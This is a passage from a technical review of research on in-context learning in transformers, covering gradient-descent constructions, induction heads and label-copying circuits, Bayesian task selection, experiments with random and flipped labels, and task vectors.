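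Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explained the match. They proved that the lowest possible training loss for one linear attention layer on normally distributed inputs comes from one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so that some directions get larger steps than others. In their formula, the factor for a direction in which the inputs have variance λ is

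1 / ( λ(n + 1)/n + T/n ),

where n is the number of demonstrations and T is the sum of the variances in all directions. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. With 20 demonstrations, the factor for the low-variance direction is about 18 times as large. With unlimited demonstrations it would be 100 times as large, so the formula is more cautious when data are scarce. Ahn and colleagues add that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proved that training by gradient descent does reach this optimum.

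The training tasks determine these factors, and the layer applies the same ones to every prompt. If all directions have the same variance, the factors are equal and the layer performs the plain gradient step of von Oswald's construction.

With more layers, the models no longer match plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that models with two or five linear attention layers beat the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to make the problem easier, described the models well. For the five-layer model, however, they could no longer use a simple rescaling to average the trained and constructed weights without hurting performance, so the evidence is mainly behavioural. Ahn and colleagues' proofs are also weaker for deeper models. They show that certain gradient-based algorithms are points where the training loss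 is flat, but mostly do not show that these algorithms are the best solutions. In von Oswald and colleagues' tests, a single softmax attention layer could not match a gradient step.

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, on inputs of eight numbers. Their main model, which had 16 layers, agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of demonstrations. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many choices of w fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the smallest such w, which is the conventional least-squares choice. When they added noise to the labels, the model matched ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty for that level of noise.

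The best-fitting method in these experiments depended on the model's depth. Only one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, and even their fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained separate small networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from a trained model's hidden states. The sum of each input times its label became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This order is consistent with computing the sum first and then solving for the weights. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

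### Faster methods than gradient descent

In the example above, least squares gives w = (1 · 3 + 2 · 3) / (1² + 2²) = 9/5 = 1.8. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that most earlier work found gradient descent, whereas the exact solution needs division. Linear attention can only multiply and add. Iterative Newton's method avoids division by improving a guess M at the reciprocal of 5, replacing M with 2M − 5M² at each step. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.1992, against a true value of 0.2. The relative error falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, while gradient descent with the learning rate used above only halves its error at each step.

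Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used this difference in speed to distinguish the two methods. They trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs of 20 numbers and fitted a new output layer to each layer's hidden states to get a prediction from every depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer advanced the prediction by roughly three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match this, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. On harder prompts, where the inputs' variance was 100 times as large in some directions as in others, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations.

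That rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer in this model, but it does not establish Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. BFGS, another such method, matched the transformer similarly well. Fu and colleagues also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method. Their comparison uses predictions at each depth, which can show how fast the error shrinks without identifying the calculation responsible. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no labels, but its proofs cover what transformers can express rather than what they learn.

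### Where the match breaks down

A model that runs least squares should keep working on numbers unlike those in its training. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers did well on prompts like those in training but failed after changes that classical methods handle exactly. One test, on a nonlinear regression task, multiplied all the labels by a constant, and another widened the range of the inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes similar failures in transformers trained on least-squares problems, and takes them as evidence that the models memorise instead of running an algorithm.

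When the inputs cover a wider range, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also fails, because its steps become too large. A model's failure on these inputs is therefore evidence against least squares but not against gradient descent. Multiplying the labels by a constant tests both methods. Least squares and gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero weights both multiply their predictions by the same constant, so a model that fails this test is following neither method exactly.

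Another kind of evidence comes from prompts altered to cause mistakes. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which such attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and between transformers trained from different random starting points. Systems that run the same algorithm should share its weaknesses, so even transformers with the same training may differ in the details of what they compute.

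### How training data decides which algorithm emerges

The studies so far mostly gave every prompt a new w. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew w from a fixed set and varied the set's size. With a small set, the best strategy for the training data is to use the stored w that best fits the demonstrations, or to average the stored ones, weighted by how well they fit. With an unlimited set, the best strategy is ridge regression, which works for any w.

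Their eight-layer transformer followed the stored-task strategy closely with up to about 64 training tasks, and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. They found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below it, more training data on the same tasks moved the model towards the stored-task strategy. Above it, more data moved the model towards ridge regression, even though the stored-task strategy would still have given a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the threshold, and extra layers raised it.

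In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside models on either side of such a divide. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the current state sets the probabilities of the next one. To predict the next state, a model can estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for any chain, or identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single states or, for better predictions, those of adjacent pairs.

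Gibson and colleagues found all four combinations at different values of K and stages of training. They compared the models' predictions with those of an ideal version of each strategy. They then traced the components responsible by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

With many chains, the model abruptly formed an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what followed them. With few chains, it formed a different circuit. The first layer encoded adjacent pairs of states, the second attention layer averaged these codes into one vector, and the last feed-forward layer used that vector and the current state to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues moved this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the model's predictions followed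 the first chain. Unlike von Oswald's construction, neither circuit computes an error between a prediction and a label.

They estimated two thresholds. Below about 94 chains, the model went straight to recalling stored chains. Between about 94 and 7,000, it first learned to estimate probabilities from the sequence, but with enough further training it switched to recall. Above about 7,000, they expect the model to keep estimating probabilities from the sequence.

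The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the model the chain's identity. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the feed-forward part that turns the vector into probabilities.

A simplified version of the recall circuit, with no induction head, could also learn to predict well on new chains if it was trained on enough different chains and its vector was large enough. Two different mechanisms can therefore make nearly optimal predictions, even on a task this simple.

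### From small transformers to language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger claim is that this equivalence holds for any weights from ordinary pretraining and for any well-defined task. They argue that the constructions and regression experiments support only the weaker claim.

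Their most serious objection is that the regression models were trained only on sequences of inputs and labels, drawn from the same family of tasks they were tested on. A language model is trained to predict ordinary text, which contains few such sequences, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. Training on regression prompts may well produce a regression algorithm that training on text does not.

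Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. In von Oswald's construction, if an input and a label each take up 4,096 numbers, more than 99.99% of the entries in W_K and W_Q must be zero, as must about 75% of those in W_V. In LLaMA-7B, the share of weights close to zero was far lower.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts zeros in the weights, and different weights can implement the same algorithm, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted. Attention scores depend only on the product of W_K and W_Q. Rotating keys and queries in the same way leaves every score unchanged, but it can fill the half of each matrix that acts on inputs with non-zero numbers. The half that acts on labels stays at zero only because inputs and labels occupy separate positions in the hidden state. If the model mixed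 them across all positions, that half could become non-zero too.

The same reply applies to a related objection from Shen and colleagues. They found that GPT-J, another language model, kept a fairly steady in-context accuracy on AGNews over a stretch of training while its attention weights continued to change, and they conclude that a proof for one particular set of weights is not enough. That is fair, but many sets of weights can carry out the same gradient step. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations, which can vary, while a fixed matrix cannot adjust to it. Softmax attention partly answers this, because its weights always add up to 1 and so produce an average for any number of demonstrations.

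None of these replies answers the objection about training. Ahn and colleagues' proof and von Oswald and colleagues' matching weights show that training can find weights that perform a gradient step, but they show this only for models trained on regression prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but conjectured that language models use similar mechanisms. Shen and colleagues, who also report differences in order sensitivity and outputs, concede that the ambitious claim may be too strong and that one restricted to certain tasks could be more reasonable. They could not search every part of LLaMA-7B for a small internal model. To support even a restricted claim, researchers would need to find such a model in a language model trained on text and show that its predictions for the question depend on errors computed from the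 demonstrations.

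## The view that attention heads match and copy earlier examples

The evidence for a small internal model comes mostly from transformers trained on regression. In language models, researchers have found more direct evidence for a simpler process, in which attention heads compare the question with the demonstrations and copy the labels of those that match. This resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new item according to the most similar stored items. The basic component of this process is the induction head, which Gibson and colleagues saw form in small transformers trained on many Markov chains.

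### How two heads continue a sequence

In the sequence "lamp, river, stone, cloud, river", the words are unrelated and each is a single token. A model that continues the pattern should predict "stone", which followed "river" the first time. One standard attention layer cannot do this, because the hidden state at "stone" starts with only that word and its position, and neither matches "river".

A previous-token head in an earlier layer uses position to attend from each token to the one before it, and adds a copy of that earlier word to the token's hidden state. The first "river" now has a record of "lamp", "stone" of "river", "cloud" of "stone", and the second "river" of "cloud". "Lamp" has nothing before it, so it attends to itself.

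The induction head is in a later layer. At the last token, W_Q reads the current word, so the query represents "river". W_K reads the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the five keys represent "lamp", "lamp", "river", "stone" and "cloud". Only the third key, at "stone", matches the query. If the match scores 4 and the other four keys score 0, softmax gives that token e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 93%, of the attention weight. W_V reads each token's own word, so the head's output is mostly "stone", which makes that word more likely to come next.

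The key and value at "stone" come from the same hidden state, but the key holds what came before and the value holds what to copy. The rule compares words without storing any particular one, so it also works on sequences the model has never seen.

### Induction heads during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. This measure is broader than performance with demonstrations because it includes any help from earlier text, such as a name that comes up again.

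In models with more than one layer, this score improved abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The advantage of the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A nat is a unit of loss, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

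That is a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues note that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

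Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, which is strong causal evidence. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing heads showed that induction heads contribute, but gave weaker evidence that they account for most of the effect. The researchers did not repeat the test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights, so their evidence there is mainly correlations and individual examples.

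In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined how training builds the circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer, without feed-forward parts, on lists of item-label pairs that ended by repeating one of the items. The trained weights had the structure described above. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the label whose stored item matched the repeated one, and the output layer produced that label.

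For a simplified version that starts from zero weights, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In practice only three of these mattered, one for each step: connecting a label to its item, matching the question to that label, and copying the label to the output. When they fixed everything else at zero, the induction head formed just as well and slightly faster. They also proved that, with only these three numbers free to change, the steps emerge in a fixed order and the total time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length of a long list would make training take about four times as long. These results explain how literal matching can arise in training, but labelling film reviews requires something more flexible.

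### From repeated words to similar examples

A new film review rarely repeats an earlier one, so a model that labels reviews by matching needs keys that represent what each review means. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-weight model that appeared to match on meaning. They tested it on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category. It also passed their strict test on repeated random tokens, so the same head can do both literal and abstract matching.

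Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that this information collects at the label tokens. In their account, a label such as "positive" gathers information from its review in the early layers, and the last token of the prompt retrieves it in later layers. They tested the first step by preventing label tokens in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to any earlier token. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect when done in the last five layers or to random other tokens.

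Their evidence for the second half is a correlation. In deep layers, the last token's attention to the different labels predicted the model's answer with an AUC-ROC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT2-XL also tended to confuse categories whose label tokens had similar keys, as one would expect if those keys control the matching.

A compression experiment gives more direct support. Wang and colleagues removed the demonstrations and kept only the stored hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". These states supply keys and values to every layer. With them, GPT-J averaged 55.6% accuracy on four tasks, against 56.8% with the full demonstrations and 40.8% when it received the same words as plain text. The label words' states therefore contain information from their examples as well as the label itself. However, when Wang and colleagues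 replaced the label words' states with those of random other words, the best of 20 sets reached 52.3%, so the information is not confined to the labels.

### Queries and keys as a measure of similarity

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied individual heads using the labels "foo" and "bar", whose meanings don't help the model. One of their prompts for GPT2-large was "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:". They translated one head's key and value vectors into the vocabulary words they most resembled. At the "bar" after "love", the value vector resembled "BAR" and "Barron", while the key vector resembled "kisses" and "love". At the "foo" after "two", the key vector resembled "three", "two" and "twelve".

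They concluded that the values hold the labels, and that W_Q and W_K together measure how similar the question is to each demonstration. They compare the two matrices to the "two towers" of a search system, where one network encodes the search, another encodes the stored items, and a dot product scores each match. This would also explain why models favour labels that appear more often in the prompt, since more copies of a label can receive more attention in total.

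For sentence classification in Llama-7B and GPT-J, Yu and Ananiadou identified six heads in each model that promote the label "foo" and six that promote "bar". Setting the six heads for the correct label to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models had switched to the other label. Removing the six heads for the wrong label raised accuracy to about 99% or higher. The intervention shows that these heads promote particular labels, but not that they match the question with similar examples.

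The evidence for matching comes from measurements of attention. When Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels in Llama-7B's prompts so that the correct answer changed from "foo" to "bar", attention from the "foo" heads to the "foo" tokens fell by 22%, and attention from the "bar" heads to the "bar" tokens rose by 91%. The label information in the values did not change in a consistent direction, so Yu and Ananiadou attribute the new answer mainly to the changes in attention.

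### Testing the steps separately

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, traced the process from the review to the answer. The model first summarises each review in the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Sentiment:". Attention heads then copy that summary into the label token, whether or not the label is correct. In later layers, heads at the question's own colon look for label tokens with similar summaries. They match against those tokens' keys, which represent the reviews, and copy the labels from their values.

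Cho and colleagues tested these steps by blocking attention between specific tokens in Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy averaged 68.6% with four demonstrations and 50.7% with none. Blocking the question's colon from attending to the labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while blocking the labels from attending to the colons before them lowered it by only 3.4. In each case, blocking the same number of other connections reduced it by less than 0.2 points.

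The steps therefore contribute, but they are not the only route, because cutting off the labels did not remove the whole 17.9-point gain from the demonstrations. Cho and colleagues suggest that the question's colon can also copy from earlier colons, where the model has already begun to predict a label. Blocking the colon-to-label step probably also had little effect because a label token can still attend directly to the words of its review. Blocking the demonstrations' colons from attending to their reviews did far more damage, lowering accuracy by 30.6 points to well below the zero-shot level. Demonstrations that the model cannot summarise properly can therefore be worse than having none.

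Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide the clearest test of what the keys and values do. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, then inserted keys or values computed from one prompt into the model's run on the other. They measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

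Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reversed the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, inserting only the label tokens' values from the exchanged prompt, in layers 21 to 29, produced 86% of the effect. In the eight heads with the sharpest attention to matching examples, inserting the keys instead moved the answer somewhat in the wrong direction.

They then replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other class, without changing the labels. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and inserting the label tokens' keys in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of that. In the eight sharpest heads, inserting the values had almost no effect. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. So at the label tokens, the key contains the sentence's class and the value contains the label that followed the sentence. This is the same as the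 "river" and "stone" example, but with a class in place of a repeated word.

This result also helps to compare matching with gradient descent. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are the small model's errors. If that model starts with zero weights, its first predictions are all zero, and one gradient step gives

prediction = (η/N) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

For linear attention, copying labels by similarity and taking a single gradient step from zero are the same calculation, because both produce a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. They differ from the second step onwards, because gradient descent would then need the values to be the remaining errors, which depend on the sentences as well as the labels. The values in Gao and Gao's eight heads hardly changed when the sentence changed, which is evidence against a multi-step algorithm in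 those heads.

The circuit in a real model uses many more heads than the two in a literal induction circuit. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads write the class into the label tokens, and about 90 later heads read it. Removing 20 of these later heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single one of the 90 contributed more than 0.09 nats. Another two dozen heads suppress the most recent label, and removing them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards the last label.

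The heads that copy labels also depend on repetition. Qwen3-4B gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label in the prompt repeats, these heads give most of their attention to the first token and copy little. Gao and Gao found an internal signal for repeated labels. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels moved attention away from the first token, which shows that the signal helps to switch on copying.

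They also followed the OLMo-2 models through training. The models learned to copy a repeated label first and to match by class last. The version with 1 billion weights never developed heads that matched by class and never learned the task.

### Removing induction heads from language models

The heads in these classification circuits match by class, so they may not be the same heads that copy random tokens. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the connection in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked every head by how well it matched repeated random tokens, replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages, and then gave the models other tasks.

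In one of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, word pairs such as "grape shark", a fruit followed by an animal, had the label "Foo", and pairs such as "couch soldier" had the label "Bar". They excluded demonstrations that shared a word with the question, so the model could not solve the task by literal copying. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B scored 99.4%. Its accuracy fell to 69.4% when they removed the top 3% of induction heads, but only to 98.3% when they removed random heads from the same layers. On a simpler task, recognising letter patterns such as "X H X H", removing induction heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 51.5%, roughly chance, while removing random heads lowered it to 79.7%. On standard language tasks, removing induction heads brought accuracy with demonstrations close to the zero-shot level.

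They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy on the letter task fell to 58.7%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. On the word pairs it was 82.2%, compared with 69.4% when the heads were removed. Matching and copying therefore explain much of what these heads contribute, but the heads also seem to do something else for more abstract categories.

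Other ablations also suggest that in-context learning depends on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, found that removing the top induction heads eliminated in-context learning in a model that turns text into speech. Random controls show that removing just any heads would not do equal damage, but they do not separate the effects of induction heads from those of function-vector heads, which pass on a description of the task instead of a copied label. Other researchers have since compared the two by ablation.

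### What the view predicts for key-value fine-tuning

After fine-tuning the key and value weights, Dai and colleagues test the model on a zero-shot prompt, which contains no earlier reviews. No token in it has a key that holds an earlier review's class and a value that holds that review's label, so the model has nothing to match and copy, however training changes W_K and W_V. Training also does not reward better matching, because each example appears on its own.

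A fine-tuned model must therefore get the label from its weights. For example, a changed W_V might make the value at "funny" directly raise the probability of "positive". The difference should be clearest with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for good reviews. If someone swaps the labels in the prompt, a model that copies them will swap its answers too, while a model that learned "foo" by fine-tuning will keep using it for good reviews until it is retrained.

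Fine-tuning can improve matching if the training prompts include demonstrations. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained W_Q and W_K so that induction heads attended more to the correct labels. The resulting model still relies on demonstrations in its prompt.

The view also predicts that removing the heads that read label tokens will eliminate much of the benefit of demonstrations but less of the benefit of key-value fine-tuning. However, the same heads attend to other tokens in a zero-shot prompt, and fine-tuning may make use of them there. If removing the heads harmed both methods, it would show that both depend on those heads, but not that both copy labels.

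The contrast should be weaker for labels with a relevant meaning, such as "positive" and "negative". Gao and Gao gave their models sentences about topics such as animals and food, and used the topic words themselves as labels. They then swapped the labels to separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the words' meanings. The demonstrations contributed 2.7 to 2.9 nats to the margin, and the meanings contributed another 2.2 to 2.7 from outside the matching circuit. Fine-tuning could strengthen the model's existing association between a good review and the word "positive" without any copying, and demonstrations might work partly through that association too.

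## The view that demonstrations select a task the model already knows

Language models train on text that includes many film reviews. A model may therefore already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones before it gets any demonstrations, and need them only to identify this as the task. If so, demonstrations select a task the model can already do.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

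Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a mathematical account. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how likely each word is to follow the others. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given a prompt with demonstrations, it infers the concept they share in the same way. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, or tasks:

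p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt).

By Bayes' rule, a task's probability given the prompt is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the prompt under that task.

One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose the model has learned only two tasks that fit, giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation, and that nationality starts with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that each demonstration is four times as likely under the nationality task, and that the unfinished line about Marie Curie favours neither. The odds for nationality start at 1 to 4 and quadruple with each demonstration, so its probability rises from 20% to 50% after one demonstration, 80% after two and 94% after three. If the nationality task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and the occupation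 task gives it 0.1, the model's probability for "Polish" rises from 0.26 with no demonstrations to 0.85 with three. The model has learned nothing new about Marie Curie, because only the probabilities of the two tasks have changed.

In general, n demonstrations multiply a rival task's odds against the right one by e^(n·r), where r is the average logarithm of the probability of a demonstration under the rival task divided by its probability under the right one. Here r is −ln 4, so three demonstrations divide the rival's odds by 64.

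Real prompts complicate this because they differ from training documents. After "German", a biography would normally go on to Einstein's occupation, whereas the prompt moves to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the model still makes the best possible prediction if the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error from these unnatural jumps. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more evidence, which comes from the inputs as well as the labels.

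They tested the theory on artificial text with five concepts, using small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that has no attention in its standard form. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. When the training text had only one concept, more demonstrations did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training, as it should if the model only selects among tasks it already knows. The LSTMs consistently beat the transformers, so this kind of selection does not require attention. The theory describes what a model should predict but does not identify which components produce the prediction.

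This view is also only an approximation for real language models. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. The property requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example sampled from its own predictions.

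### Prompts with random labels

If demonstrations mainly identify the task, wrong labels should do little harm. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggest sentiment classification even when the labels are wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing each label with a random one from the same set. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, in two ways each, and counted these as 12 models. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label.

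On 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. Removing all the labels or all the inputs brought performance close to or below the zero-shot level. The demonstrations therefore seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the format.

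This is hard to explain if models only copy labels from matching examples, since copying random labels would produce random answers. It fits Xie and colleagues' theory better. However, the averages hide large differences between datasets. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that random labels matter when probabilities are measured as well as accuracy. They tested language models on nine tasks with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. LLaMA-2 70B, the largest LLaMA-2 model, did worse with random labels on every task. On SST-2, its average log-probability for the correct label fell by 0.51 nats, or about 40% in probability. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect because they measured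 only accuracy, used just 16 demonstrations, tested mostly smaller models and included tasks on which performance may have been close to chance.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The two results are compatible if demonstrations help in two ways. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, regardless of how they are paired, and applies what it already knows. In task learning, it learns a new input-label mapping from the pairs.

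The study measured recognition alone by giving the demonstrations random labels. It measured learning by removing all instructions and replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned at random for each prompt. Both tests covered 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more demonstrations, but even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 percentage points. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with the usual ones.

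Flipping the labels in a prompt separates recognising a known task from learning the mapping between inputs and labels. If every good review in the prompt is labelled "negative", a model that only recognises the task will still call the next good review "positive", while one that learns the mapping will call it "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2023) scored answers against the original labels, so following the flipped ones lowered accuracy. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models changed much less and rarely fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about 50%.

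Instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, mattered as well as size. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but instruction-tuned versions did not fall below chance. Instruction tuning also improved performance with the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest PaLM model. It therefore seems to strengthen both the ability to learn from demonstrations and the reliance on familiar meanings, but the reliance more.

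Later tests on small models gave mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models given flipped labels followed them 51.6% of the time on IMDB film reviews and 52.6% on SST-2, about the rate expected from guessing. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights, including models that use little or no attention, learned flipped labels on some tasks. The models with attention gained most from extra demonstrations.

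A model that succeeds with invented labels may not have learned a whole task. If it sees good reviews labelled "foo", it may recognise sentiment as the relevant distinction and learn only which label goes with which sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models can learn a new task from demonstrations. They asked models to identify which of two members of their research team had written a private message. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned the two people's styles in training, yet LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than guessing. But when the demonstrations contradicted a model's existing preferences, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new labels.

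Models therefore both recognise tasks they already know and learn new ones from the demonstrations, in proportions that depend on the model, the task and the labels. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) also found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

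### Task vectors

If demonstrations select a task, the selection should be detectable in the model's hidden states. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found a hidden state that reflects the selected task and can be moved between prompts. They ran the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where the correct next word is the colour of a plum, and saved the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer. This saved state is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the model could answer "Yellow".

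The plum is a dummy question. Without it, the vector might contain information about corn, and the test would not separate the task from the answer. The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so the later layers cannot attend to them, and any information from the demonstrations has to pass through the one vector.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. In every model, the replacement worked best at a middle layer. Task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, whereas the models reached only 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, even when they came from different demonstrations. "English" was one of the ten vocabulary words that a French-to-English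 vector most resembled, although the word had not appeared in the prompt.

They also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet, the model normally got 92% right. After they inserted a vector for capitalising letters, it capitalised correctly 77% of the time, even though the later layers could still attend to the original demonstrations. An inserted vector can therefore override the demonstrations, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on such a vector alone, because inserting it also erased whatever else the arrow's hidden state contained.

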